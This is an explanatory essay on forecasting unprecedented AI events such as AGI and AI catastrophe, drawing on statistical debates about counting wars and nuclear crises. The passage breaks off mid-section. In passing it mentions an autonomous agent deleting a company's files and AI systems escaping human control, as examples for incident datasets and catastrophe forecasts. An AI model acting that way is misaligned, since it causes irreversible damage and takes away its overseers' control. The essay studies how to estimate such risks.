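# Estimating the Probability of Unprecedented AI Events: Lessons from the Study of War

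## What does it mean to give a probability to something that has never happened?

An unprecedented event is one of a kind that has never occurred, so there is no past frequency on which to base its probability. Many of the best-known forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) concern such events. Some are about AI catastrophes, in which AI systems, or people misusing them, cause very large harm. Others are about transformative milestones, which are specified AI achievements that forecasters expect to greatly change science, the economy or society. Political scientists who study war have worked on a related problem for decades, because wars are rare and unlike one another, yet governments still need some idea of how likely the next one is.

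How likely is it that, by 2050, AI will cause a disaster that kills, within five years, more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period? The threshold comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

The same panel also considered whether "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) would arrive before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much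 to run as the equivalent human labour. Because someone has to judge whether a system meets these conditions, the institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would come to agree that AGI exists, so the panellists were, strictly speaking, forecasting their own future opinion.

Neither question has a frequency to look up. A frequency requires counting how many times something has happened and how many times it could have happened. For both questions the first count is zero, and the occasions to include in the second are hard even to define. One could count years since the first computers, AI systems released, or powerful new technologies since the steam engine, and each choice would give a different denominator. The milestone can also arrive only once, and after that its date is a matter of historical record.

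### Frequency and degree of belief

People who disagree about such forecasts often disagree about what a probability is. On the frequency interpretation, a probability is the proportion of times an outcome would occur over a very long run of repetitions under essentially the same conditions. A coin has a 50% chance of landing heads if about half of a great many tosses would land heads. This definition works well for roulette wheels, lotteries and shuffled cards, but poorly for a referendum on leaving a union, because nobody can rerun the vote under the same government, economic climate and campaign.

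The alternative is to treat a probability as a degree of belief, which measures how strongly a person expects something given what they know. The statistician David Spiegelhalter illustrates the difference in *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (2024). He asks for the probability that a coin will land heads, and people say "50–50". He then tosses it, peeks, covers it and asks again. Most people hesitate and repeat their answer, although the coin has landed and no randomness is left, so their number now describes their own ignorance. Spiegelhalter sometimes uses a coin with two heads to show that even their answer before the toss rested on their trust in him.

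Degrees of belief are personal but still subject to rules. The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey showed in 1926 that the laws of probability follow from consistent preferences among gambles. Someone who gives a referendum a 60% chance of passing and a 60% chance of failing should be willing to pay £60 for a ticket worth £100 if it passes, and another £60 for a ticket worth £100 if it fails. Together the tickets cost £120 and return £100 whatever the result. Anyone whose probabilities break the rules is open to a sure loss of this kind.

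The rules of probability constrain forecasts even of events that have never occurred. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Harford (2026) takes this remark as the starting point for *The problem with P(doom)*, whose title uses the shorthand for the probability of such an outcome. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the institute's expert panel put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 2%. If everyone dies within a decade, then more than 10% of humanity has died by 2050, so anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure must also give the panel's event a probability of more than 10%. That is at least five times the panel's estimate.

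Two people can hold consistent beliefs and still give very different probabilities to the same event, and the rules of probability can't determine who is right. Spiegelhalter thinks that no "true" probability exists for either of them to be close to, except in a few settings such as games of chance, genetics and the physics of gases. He draws on the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti, who wrote that "probability does not exist". Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, objects that readers often misunderstand this line, because de Finetti rejected only the idea that probability is an objective property of the world.

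We can still test a forecaster by looking at many forecasts together. If it rains on about 70% of the days for which a meteorologist gave a 70% chance of rain, the meteorologist is well calibrated, and we have grounds for trusting the next such number. This test again relies on frequency, this time how often a person's judgements come true, so it takes many resolved forecasts of a similar kind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out that experts may know a great deal about AI systems but have no track record on the arrival of AGI itself. Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to test, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whom Harford quotes, called a 10% figure "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".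 Some critics go further and argue that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy.

### Reference class, base rate and exchangeability

In practice most forecasters mix the two ideas. They start with how often the outcome occurred in past cases that seem similar, then adjust that frequency by judgement. The past cases are called the reference class, and the frequency is called the base rate.

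Suppose that, in a car insurer's records, 6 of every 100 drivers under 21 made a claim last year, compared with 2 of every 100 drivers over 40. If a 20-year-old applies for cover, the insurer can set a price from the 6% base rate for her age group without knowing anything else about her. But she also lives in a village, drives only on Sundays and owns a small car. Each of these facts puts her in a narrower class with its own base rate. The drivers in a narrower class are more like her, but there are fewer of them, so the rate is less certain. The narrowest class contains only the applicant, which leaves the insurer no past cases to count. An insurer with millions of customers can choose a class that is fairly narrow but still large enough to give a useful rate. Forecasting the referendum is harder because the class might be all referendums, or only those on leaving a union, of which there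 may be a handful.

Using a base rate at all involves a further assumption, exchangeability. With a coin it means that only the number of heads matters and not the order: a person who regards the tosses as exchangeable gives the sequence heads, heads, tails the same probability as tails, heads, heads. De Finetti proved in 1931 that someone who holds this belief about a sequence, however long it runs, must act as if each toss had the same unknown chance θ of landing heads. In symbols, the probability of any particular sequence of n tosses with k heads is

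P = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ)

where F is the person's own spread of belief over the possible values of θ. As the tosses accumulate, they drive out the values of θ that fit them badly, and two people who began with different F's will usually come to agree. Before any toss, the probability of heads is simply the average of θ under F. The data contribute nothing because there are none, and the whole answer comes from what the person believed beforehand.

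Someone forecasting an AI catastrophe is in a similar position. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, point out that in most sciences the starting belief matters little because evidence soon outweighs it, but in the study of human extinction evidence is so sparse that the starting belief matters a great deal. Each year without an AI catastrophe can be treated as a coin toss that came up tails if past years are exchangeable with future ones, but a forecaster who expects the AI systems of the 2030s to differ greatly from those of the 2010s will not accept that assumption.

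Drivers and wars differ from one another more than coin tosses do, so statisticians use a looser assumption, that cases are exchangeable. This means that once the measured variables are known, knowing which case is which doesn't improve the prediction. Two 20-year-olds with the same car, postcode and driving record are exchangeable to an insurer who knows only those facts, but not to a friend who knows that one of them texts at the wheel. Statisticians use the term "unmeasured heterogeneity" for differences like this, which affect the outcome but aren't captured by the measured variables.

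### Ways of being unprecedented

"It has never happened" can mean several things, and the difference affects which past cases a forecaster can use.

When no event of the kind has happened, as with AGI as the panel defined it, a forecaster can try to split the event into steps that do have precedents. If the event E can happen only through A and then B, its probability is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(E given A and B). Beard and colleagues cite several researchers who used this approach to estimate the chance that laboratory work on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic. The result is only as reliable as the estimates that go into it, and it leaves out any route to the event that nobody thought of.

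In other cases, events of the kind have happened, but never on the scale in question. Influenza pandemics, for example, have killed many people, but none has ended civilisation. The usual approach is to assume that the sizes of events follow some mathematical distribution, fit it to the small and medium-sized ones, and use it to estimate the chance of one far larger than any on record. The estimate depends heavily on where the threshold is set, and thresholds for AI catastrophe vary widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, gave more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of catastrophic harm. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a "major harm event" with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The first death toll is 20,000 times the second. A threshold of ten per cent of humanity, some 800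 million people, would be 800 times higher than a million.

Finally, there may be plenty of events of the right kind and size on record, but the conditions that produced them have changed. Simply extending the past trend assumes stationarity, meaning that the process does not change over time. A home insurer with a century of flood records for a valley can no longer assume this when a dam opens upstream. Cybercrime poses the same problem in AI forecasting. The FBI reported $10.3 billion in losses for 2022 and nearly $21 billion for 2025. Forecasters could extend that series, but attackers and defenders now have tools that they lacked when it began. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore asked its panel for separate forecasts of losses under slow and rapid AI progress.

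A question can fall under more than one of these headings, depending on how we describe it. For example, a disaster in which AI-run military systems kill a tenth of humanity is new in scale if we see it as a war, but new in kind if we see it as machines escaping human control.

### How researchers count wars

War makes a useful comparison because it poses these problems in a milder form. Wars are rare. Of the 144 states in the international system at some time between 1816 and 1965, 77 fought no international war in that period. Wars also vary in size, from brief border conflicts to the Second World War, and they matter enough that scholars have spent decades arguing over how to estimate their likelihood. But these scholars have many recorded cases and can argue over whether to count them together. On most definitions, AI catastrophe has never happened, so AI forecasters have no cases to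 group.

The cases come largely from the Correlates of War project, which J. David Singer, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, founded in 1963. The historian Melvin Small joined him (Correlates of War Project, *History*). Others had already gathered statistics on war, but Small and Singer wanted a list that other people could check. In *Patterns in International Warfare, 1816–1965* (1970), they complained that most earlier scholars had either told anecdotes about a few famous wars or counted every kind of violence, and had seldom stated their rules.

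Under the current rules, set out in Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War*, a war is sustained combat between organised armed forces that causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths among all participants within twelve months. The total includes soldiers who die of wounds, or of disease in the war zone, but not civilians, and a massacre of disarmed prisoners is not a war. A state counts as a participant if it loses at least 100 people or has at least 1,000 in active combat. The project sorts wars by who is fighting: states against states (interstate wars), a state against an outside non-state group, groups within a state, and non-state groups across or beyond state borders. The list begins in 1816 because Singer and Small believed that the international system after the Napoleonic Wars was distinctive, so they judged which conditions were similar enough to group together before they counted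 any wars.

Counting by these rules still takes judgement. Sources may give death tolls for the same war that differ by a factor of two or three, and governments have reasons to understate or exaggerate them. Where only total casualties are available, the project's researchers assume three wounded for every soldier killed. They classify the Vietnam War as a civil war until 1965, when the United States started bombing the North, and put it in a different category after that, so one conflict fills more than one entry. The rules have also changed. The researchers at first left out the deaths of non-state fighters in colonial wars because they lacked reliable figures, and including them later significantly increased the number of such wars on the list. *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* (Stam, Reiter and Horowitz, 2014) applied the project's own criteria to the project's 95 interstate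 wars and concluded that more than 30% needed a correction to at least one key entry, such as who took part, who started it or whether it was a war at all.

A list of wars alone cannot yield a base rate, because it leaves out the occasions when war did not happen. One remedy is to include lesser confrontations. The Correlates of War Project's *data sets* include one of militarised disputes, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. The other remedy, and the usual one in statistical work on war, is to count dyad-years. A dyad-year is one pair of states observed in one year, so France and Germany in 1913 are one row in the table, and France and Germany in 1914 are another. The Correlates of War Project's *COW War Data, 1816 – 2007* includes a dyadic file that counts two states as at war only if each has either lost at least 100 people in battles with the other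 or sent at least 1,000 troops into them.

A researcher who works with pairs of states has far more data than one who works with wars, though the history behind both is the same. A system of n states contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. By Small and Singer's count, there were 23 states in 1816, which makes 253 pairs, and 124 in 1965, which makes 7,626. Nearly all of these pairs were at peace. A war with many participants also sets many pairs against each other, so the 50 interstate wars on their list put 209 pairs of states on opposite sides. Scholars disagree about whether all the pairs belong in one analysis.

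## Can wars be counted together?

In spring 2001 the journal *International Organization* devoted part of an issue to this disagreement. In the opening article, *Dirty Pool*, the political scientists Donald Green, Soo Yeon Kim and David Yoon objected to the way most researchers analysed dyad-years, which was to put every pair of states into one table and fit one equation to all of them. Statisticians call this pooling. Their main example was the "democratic peace", the finding that democracies get into fewer militarised disputes with one another than other pairs of states do. This central result of the field disappeared when Green, Kim and Yoon changed one assumption.

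Oneal and Russett (2001) defended the finding in *Clear and Clean*, while Beck and Katz (2001) attacked the method in *Throwing out the Baby with the Bath Water*. King (2001) sorted out the competing claims in *Proper Nouns and Methodological Propriety*, partly by exchanging simulation code with the other participants. He thought that if the objection and the proposed cure were both right, most statistical studies of military conflict were invalid.

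### One baseline or many

The usual equation in these studies is a logistic regression, or logit, which converts a weighted sum of measured variables into a probability between 0 and 1. With democracy as the only variable, the pooled version is

P(yᵢₜ = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βxᵢₜ))

Here yᵢₜ equals 1 if pair i has a dispute in year t, xᵢₜ is the pair's democracy score, and β measures how strongly democracy raises or lowers the risk. Researchers usually add other variables, such as distance, trade and relative military strength, each with its own weight. The baseline α is the part of the risk that doesn't depend on the variables, and it is the same for every pair. If India and Pakistan had the same values for these variables as two peaceful neighbours, the equation would give both pairs the same chance of a dispute.

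Green, Kim and Yoon replaced α with αᵢ, a separate baseline for each pair:

P(yᵢₜ = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αᵢ + βxᵢₜ))

These baselines, called "fixed effects", account for anything about a pair that stays constant over the period, such as a shared border or an old grudge, whether or not anyone has measured it. β then describes change within pairs, such as whether two states have fewer disputes in years when both are more democratic.

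They illustrated the danger of a single baseline with a diagram in which two variables are negatively related within each of two pairs of states, but a line drawn through all the points slopes upwards. Suppose, for example, that between one decade and the next, trade between two neighbouring states rises from 8 units to 10 while their disputes fall from 5 to 3. Over the same period, trade between two distant states rises from 1 unit to 3 while their disputes fall from 2 to none. Within each pair, every extra unit of trade goes with one dispute fewer. But the best single line through the four points rises by about a third of a dispute per unit of trade, because the neighbours both trade more and fight more. A researcher who pooled the data would conclude that trade causes conflict. With a baseline of 13 for the neighbours, 3 for the distant pair and a common slope of −1, the equation fits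 all four points exactly.

### What happened to the democratic peace

To compare the rival results, King converted them into relative risks. Each is the probability of a dispute for a pair that scores −5 on a democracy scale from −10 to +10, divided by the probability for the same pair at +5. Because disputes are rare, the relative risk is close to e^(−10β), so a β of −0.059 gives 1.8. This means that a fall from moderately democratic to moderately undemocratic raises the probability of a dispute by 80%. A relative risk of 1.0 means that democracy makes no difference.

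| Analysis | Years | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Green, Kim and Yoon, one baseline for all pairs | 1951–92 | 1.8 |
| Green, Kim and Yoon, a baseline for each pair | 1951–92 | 1.0 |
| Oneal and Russett, one baseline, allowing for dependence over time | 1885–1992 | 1.7 |
| Oneal and Russett, a baseline for each pair | 1885–1992 | 1.4 |
| Oneal and Russett, a baseline for each pair, allowing for dependence over time | 1885–1992 | 1.7 |
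| King and Langche Zeng, a baseline for each pair | 1951–65 | 0.9 |
| King and Langche Zeng, a baseline for each pair | 1965–85 | 0.8 |
| King and Langche Zeng, a baseline for each pair | 1985–92 | 6.0 |

Oneal and Russett blamed the 1.0 on the short period. Fixed effects use only change within a pair of states, and between 1951 and 1992 most pairs changed little in their democracy scores or their record of disputes. Once they extended the series back to the 1880s, democracy mattered again. But King pointed out that more years add information only if pairs in 1890 and in 1990 follow the same equation, which is a stronger assumption than the one Green, Kim and Yoon had objected to.

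The last three rows suggest that they did not follow the same equation even after 1951. With separate baselines, democracy had no protective effect until the mid-1980s and then a sixfold one. King and Zeng came across this while looking for an example for a different paper. The 6.0 rests on eight years of data that span the end of the Cold War, and King didn't compute margins of error for any of these ratios, so it would be rash to read much into the gap between 1.0 and 1.4 or the exact size of the last figure. The effect was much steadier over time when he used one baseline for all pairs. Still, such a large change between periods suggests that the process isn't stationary or that separate baselines measure it poorly.

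### Pairs that never fought

Beck and Katz took the second view because estimating a separate baseline αᵢ for each pair of states discards the pairs that never had a dispute, which is a problem when events are rare. Consider a pair with 42 peaceful years. A statistical program looks for the baseline that makes this record as probable as possible. Lowering αᵢ always makes 42 years of peace more probable, so the program keeps lowering it towards minus infinity. The chance of a dispute then falls to zero in every year whatever the value of β, so the pair's democracy, trade and location have no influence on the result. In the data of Green, Kim and Yoon, 2,877 of the 3,075 pairs stayed at peace. The estimate of what causes disputes came from the other 198, and 116 of those had a single dispute each.

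Beck and Katz compared this to a study of a gene and a cancer. Suppose that 90% of people without the gene stay free of the cancer, against 50% of people with the gene, so the gene clearly matters. If a researcher follows these people for five years and gives each one a separate baseline, everybody who stayed healthy drops out of the analysis. Only cancer patients remain, the 10% of one group and the 50% of the other who fell ill, and the researcher will probably conclude that the gene has nothing to do with the disease.

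Green, Kim and Yoon knew that peaceful pairs dropped out. Their estimator, which the econometrician Gary Chamberlain devised, avoids calculating the baselines at all. It takes as given how many disputes a pair had over the whole period and asks only in which years they fell. For a pair with one dispute, the probability that it came in year t is

e^(βxₜ) / Σₛ e^(βxₛ)

where the sum runs over all the years s in which researchers observed the pair. The baseline has cancelled out. For a pair with no disputes there is no year to explain, so it contributes nothing. King had two complaints about this. The method treats the total number of disputes as known in advance, which is odd when the aim is to explain how they came about. And since it never produces a baseline, it never produces a probability either. It yields relative risks, and a relative risk of 2 could describe a rise from one in a billion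 to two in a billion or a rise from 40% to 80%. A forecaster needs to know which.

Researchers have disagreed about whether years of peace count as evidence about the causes of war. Green, Kim and Yoon argued that discovering a new set of pairs of democracies that had always been at peace would teach us nothing about democracy, because we would not know how likely those pairs were to fight in the first place. Beck and Katz admitted that this was logically possible, since two democracies might be at peace because, for example, both grow green beans. But they thought it strange to discard the only theoretical explanation on offer, and they noted that the same reasoning would forbid any comparison between different people or countries outside an experiment. Oneal and Russett could not believe that the pairs that never had a dispute held no information about the causes of war. King reports that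 these pairs made up 97,150 annual observations, or 84% of the total, in their longer series.

King's own objection is the most fundamental. Under fixed effects, the United States and Canada are at peace while Iran and Iraq are not because one pair is the United States and Canada and the other is Iran and Iraq. Nothing learned about either pair could change that explanation, however good the data, because the pairs' identities already account for the difference.

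### Calling a case unique

None of this justified using a single baseline. King called the problem that Green, Kim and Yoon had identified "unambiguous and monumentally important", and Beck and Katz ended their critique by agreeing that data on many units over many years are seldom homogeneous. Pooling still requires exchangeability, and the usual variables are too crude to ensure it. Most people would expect more conflict between Iran and Iraq than between the United States and Mexico, even after allowing for distance, military strength, alliances, democracy and recent disputes.

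Historians and regional specialists often object to statistics on war because each war is unique. Taken literally, this objection would rule out all statistics, since everything is unique in some respect, yet insurers can price policies. King read it instead as a denial of exchangeability. On this reading, the specialist claims to know something about the case that affects the outcome and isn't among the measured variables, so the useful reply is to ask what it is.

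King's counts allow a rough check on how much the pairs differ. If all 3,075 had run the same small risk of a dispute each year, and about 94% had none, chance alone would leave around 190 pairs with exactly one dispute and six or seven with more than one. The actual numbers are 116 and 82, so disputes are more concentrated in a few pairs than equal risk can explain. This rules out treating the pairs as interchangeable before any variables are taken into account. The gap does not measure what those variables miss, however, because some of it must come from things researchers do measure, such as a common border, and some from quarrels that resume after a first clash.

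The harm from an unmeasured difference between pairs of states depends on whether it is correlated with the variables being studied. If historical animosity were unrelated to how democratic the states are, leaving it out would mostly make the estimates look more or less certain than they should. But if animosity is more common among undemocratic pairs, part of its effect will be mistaken for an effect of democracy.

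King thought that the best remedy by far was to measure the missing variable. He offered a lesser one for the meantime. A researcher who can name the missing variable can often work out which way its absence pushes the estimate, because in a linear model

estimated effect = true effect + (association of the missing variable with democracy × effect of the missing variable on disputes)

Pairs with more animosity are probably less democratic, and animosity probably makes disputes more likely. The product of a negative association and a positive effect is negative, so leaving animosity out biases the estimated effect of democracy in the negative direction, which is also the supposed direction of its true effect. The pooled estimate of 1.8 is therefore likely to overstate how much democracy protects. This reasoning is only a guide for a logit, which isn't linear, and it depends on King's guesses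 about animosity, but it suggests the direction of the bias even though nobody has measured animosity.

### Partial pooling

King's other suggestion, which Beck and Katz shared, was to stop choosing between one baseline for everybody and a completely separate one for each pair. Under partial pooling, also known as hierarchical modelling, each pair's estimate is a compromise between its own record and the record of pairs like it. In the simplest version the compromise is a weighted average:

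estimate = (n × own rate + m × group rate) / (n + m)

n is the number of years for which researchers have observed the pair, and m measures how alike the members of the group are, expressed as an equivalent number of years of extra data. In a hypothetical example, the members of a group of neighbouring states have a dispute in 5% of years on average, and m is 40.

| Pair | Years observed | Disputes | Own rate | Partially pooled estimate |
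|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 25% | 15% |
| B | 40 | 0 | 0% | 2.5% |
| C | 4 | 1 | 25% | 6.8% |
| D | 0 | 0 | none | 5% |

Pairs A and C have the same observed rate, but A's is based on 40 years of data and C's on only four, so C's estimate moves most of the way back to the group's 5%. Pair B has never had a dispute. Fixed effects would estimate its risk as zero and drop it from the analysis. Here its estimated risk is low but positive, and its 40 years without a dispute also lower the group average used to estimate the other pairs' risks. Pair D, which might be two newly independent states, gets the group rate because there is no other information about it.

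The researcher does not have to set m by opinion, because it can be estimated, at least roughly, from how widely the pairs' records vary. If all the pairs in the group really had a 5% risk, fewer than one in 200 would have seven or more disputes over 40 years. If such pairs turn up often, the group is less alike than the researcher supposed, and m should be smaller. A huge m gives every pair the group rate, which is complete pooling, while an m of zero bases each pair's estimate only on its own record. Estimating m is therefore a way to estimate how unique the cases are.

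Standard hierarchical models are difficult to apply to war for two reasons. First, they treat the unmeasured differences between pairs of states as unrelated to democracy and the other variables. This rules out the bias that started the argument, and King insisted that researchers drop the assumption, which he said was not hard to do. Second, the pairs overlap, since the United States, for example, belongs to more than a hundred of them. King knew of no ready-made model for this, but thought the closest statistical work was on salamanders, in which biologists paired each male with each female in turn and recorded whether they mated.

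Beck and Katz proposed another family of models, called "split population" models, which come from medicine. These models assume that some patients are cured for good while others will eventually relapse. Similarly, some pairs of states may never fight, while others just haven't fought yet. A long peace makes it more likely that a pair belongs to the safe group, but doesn't prove it.

### Where causes matter

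The fixed-effects and pooled equations both have a single β, so in both, democracy has the same effect on the odds of a dispute in every pair. A year before the symposium, Beck, King and Zeng (2000) had questioned that too, in *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*. To explain why findings about war changed so much from article to article, they conjectured that the causes of conflict have tiny effects in the great majority of pairs, and large and stable effects in the few where conflict is already fairly likely. Swaziland and St. Lucia have practically no chance of going to war, so if one became slightly less democratic, nobody could detect the difference. If Iran and Iraq became slightly more democratic, the risk of war between them might fall a great deal.

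In an ordinary logit, the same change in odds already has a larger absolute effect on riskier pairs. Halving the odds of a dispute lowers a 30% risk to about 18%, but lowers a risk of one in 100,000 to one in 200,000. Beck and colleagues made a stronger claim, that the change in the odds itself differs from pair to pair. If so, a pooled estimate averages thousands of effects near zero with a few large ones, and adding or removing a few risky pairs can change the result. Some researchers had dealt with this by keeping only pairs they considered "at risk". That can introduce a selection effect, because the rules for deciding who is at risk often depend on who has fought.

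To test the conjecture, they used 23,529 dyad-years from 1947 to 1989, restricted to neighbours and pairs that included a major power. A new dispute began in 976 of them, or 4.1%. They fitted a standard logit and a neural network to the years up to 1985. The neural network combined about 25 logit curves, so that the effect of one variable could depend on all the others. They then used both models to forecast disputes from 1986 to 1989.

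The logit never gave any pair as much as a 50% chance of a dispute, so in effect it always forecast peace, which is right about 96% of the time. In those four years 84 disputes began. The neural network gave a probability above 50% to 14 of them (16.7%) and to about 14 cases that stayed peaceful. It was still the first statistical model the three researchers knew of that had correctly forecast any dispute as more likely than not from yearly data.

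The network's estimates for democracy also fit the conjecture. Democracy had no visible effect where other conditions made conflict unlikely, but where they made it likely, a move along the democracy scale could change the probability of a dispute by as much as 40 percentage points. Recent conflict mattered in a similar way. Among high-risk pairs, the estimated chance of a new dispute one year after the last was close to 80% in the network and below 25% in the logit.

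Scott de Marchi, Christopher Gelpi and Jeffrey Grynaviski challenged this in *Untangling Neural Nets* (2004). They argued that a properly specified logit does better than the neural network on these data, and that neural networks are harder to use and interpret. Beck, King and Zeng replied in *Theory and Evidence in International Conflict* (2004) that the comparison had not held the two models to the same standard. By their calculation, the network improved on the critics' logit by as much as that logit improved on a model with no theoretical variables. They also pointed out that a logit is mathematically a limiting case of a neural network, so the network can reproduce it if the simple shape is correct, whereas a logit can't find a pattern that its equation leaves out. But a flexible model can also mistake noise for a pattern. The only way to tell the difference is to test the model on data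 that were not used to fit it, and both sides agreed that such tests were needed. According to Beck and colleagues, the critics' results were also consistent with the conjecture, which makes it the better-supported half of the 2000 article.

If the conjecture is right, including thousands of safe cases helps to estimate how rare an outcome is, but it can hide the factor that makes the outcome likely in dangerous cases. Nuclear crises are the extreme example, because there are few of them and all are dangerous.

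### Whether the rows are sound

Better statistical methods don't help if the data are wrong. The standard list of interstate wars treats a world war as one case. Stam and colleagues revised the list and, among other changes, split large wars into component wars and recorded who started each one and how it ended. This matters for pooling because a study of whether the side that attacks first tends to win will have different cases, and perhaps a different answer, depending on which version it uses.

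The rows are also less independent than they look. Suppose that a researcher treats Germany and Poland in 1939 as one case and Germany and Britain in 1939 as another. Britain declared war because Germany had invaded Poland, so the second case is largely a consequence of the first. Carlson, Incerti and Aronow (2021), in *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations*, show what this does to the arithmetic. The variance of the average of two outcomes, Y₁ and Y₂, is

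¼ (Var Y₁ + Var Y₂) + ½ Cov(Y₁, Y₂)

and a researcher who takes the pairs to be independent leaves out the last term. If each outcome has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the researcher will report 0.5 when the right figure is 0.75. With over a hundred states, each belonging to over a hundred pairs, the omitted terms add up.

Carlson and colleagues reanalysed every empirical article with data on pairs of states that *International Organization* published between January 2014 and January 2020. On average, the published standard errors, which measure how far an estimate might be off by chance, were about half the size they should have been. Because a standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent observations, this is roughly equivalent to counting four times as much evidence as the researchers had. About two thirds of the statistically significant findings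 remained significant after the correction. That figure is optimistic, because the correction covers only pairs that have a state in common. It misses other connections, such as when an alliance between two states provokes one between two of their rivals.

John Vasquez and Brandon Valeriano have argued that the wars on the list are of different kinds, and that some kinds have different causes from others. Their typology divides wars partly by the number of participants, and they recommend explaining the simplest wars, those with one state on each side, before the complicated ones. If they are right, a rate for "war" is an average over several processes, and it will be misleading once the mixture of wars changes.

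Scholars usually study civil wars and wars between states separately, but in *Combining Civil and Interstate Wars*, Cunningham and Lemke (2013) questioned whether there is any good reason to do so. The leading theories of why bargaining breaks down apply to both kinds of war. Each side may misjudge the other's strength, doubt that the other will keep a promise, or be fighting over something that is hard to divide. Cunningham and Lemke analyzed the two kinds together, examining how wars start, how long they last and how they end, and found that most variables had similar effects in both.

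This is a fairly direct test of pooling, and the results favored it more than most historians would have guessed. But the effects were similar for most variables, not for every variable, and similar effects can occur with very different baselines, which was what Green, Kim and Yoon were worried about. A scholar therefore has some support for applying the estimated effect of, say, a country's wealth from one kind of war to the other, but would need a separate argument to do the same with the rate at which wars break out.

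### Names and variables

By the end of the exchange, nobody argued that pairs of states are interchangeable, and almost nobody accepted that each pair needs its own baseline. Uniqueness turned out to be a matter of degree, and it can be partly tested. A researcher can check whether the pairs' records vary more than chance would explain, whether knowing the states' names improves forecasts that already include the variables, or whether an equation fitted to one group of cases predicts another. These tests can't detect a difference that has not yet affected any recorded case.

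The same standard applies to datasets of AI incidents. Such a dataset might contain a fatal self-driving car crash, a chatbot's dangerous medical advice and an autonomous agent's deletion of a company's files. Dividing the number of incidents by the number of systems in use gives a rate, but the rate carries over to a new system only if that system is exchangeable with the old ones given what the dataset records. The people who compile the dataset therefore have to name the variables that are supposed to make the cases comparable. Plausible ones are what the system can do without a person's approval, how many people depend on it, and how quickly somebody can switch it off. If the developer's name still predicts incidents after accounting for these variables, the dataset is missing something important, and it may be possible to find out what. A later section takes up the harder question of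 which past events to include.

People sometimes reject any such table because advanced AI is unlike everything that came before. In the terms Green, Kim and Yoon used in 2001, they are giving AI a fixed effect, a baseline of its own. They may be right to, but Green, Kim and Yoon's method could not estimate the baseline of a unit with no recorded events. Anyone who takes this view therefore gives up the evidence for a low probability of catastrophe as well as the evidence for a high one.

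## What if the most important cases are the fewest?

No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war. The United States used nuclear weapons twice in August 1945, when no other country had any, and nobody has used one in war since. Scholars who want to know what makes nuclear war more or less likely therefore study crises, the confrontations in which leaders feared that fighting might start or spread. By one count, nuclear-armed states confronted each other in only 20 crises between 1946 and 2001, from the Korean War to the standoff after gunmen attacked India's parliament.

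In January 2013, *International Organization*, the journal that had published the argument over pooling, ran two statistical studies of nuclear weapons in crises. They seemed to contradict each other, and historians as well as statisticians joined the dispute that followed.

### Two studies in one issue

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Kroenig, a political scientist, asked which side wins a confrontation between two nuclear-armed states. He treated a crisis as a contest in taking risks, where each side can give in or hold out and accept some chance of nuclear war. In a simplified version of the theory, a state that values the stakes at v and would lose c in a nuclear war holds out as long as the probability of war stays below v/c. If the loss would be 20 times the value of the stakes, the state tolerates a risk of up to 5%. If a larger arsenal halves that loss,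 the state tolerates up to 10%, and its opponent is more likely to give in first.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, asked whether nuclear weapons help states compel others. Compellence means using threats to make another state change what it is doing or give something up, while deterrence means using them to stop it from acting. Sechser had compiled a dataset of compellent threats because, as he explained in *Militarized Compellent Threats*, the standard datasets did not separate the two. He and Fuhrmann argued that nuclear weapons are poor tools for taking territory, and that carrying out a nuclear threat would do the threatening state more harm than most disputes are worth, so targets don't believe such threats.

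| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the side with the larger arsenal win? | Do states with nuclear weapons make more successful threats? |
| Cases | 52: both sides of 26 pairings, in 20 crises | 210 threats over nine decades, by states with and without nuclear weapons |
| Success | A clear victory; compromise, stalemate and defeat all count as failure | The target gives way without the challenger having to take what it wants by force |
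| Finding | The side with more weapons succeeded 53% of the time, the other side 15% | Both groups of states succeeded at about the same rate |

Both findings could be true. A commentary from the think tank CNAS (2014) pointed out that nuclear weapons might be poor tools of coercion in general, but that nuclear superiority might still matter in the few crises where both countries have them and the risk of nuclear war is higher. The two sides of the debate had already attacked each other's data in a series of blog posts in March 2013.

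### How 20 crises became 52 cases

Kroenig's dataset contains two rows for the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, one coded as a US victory and one as a Soviet defeat. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* (2013), Sechser and Fuhrmann compared this to counting every voter in an exit poll twice, once as voting for one candidate and once as voting against the other, and then claiming twice the sample.

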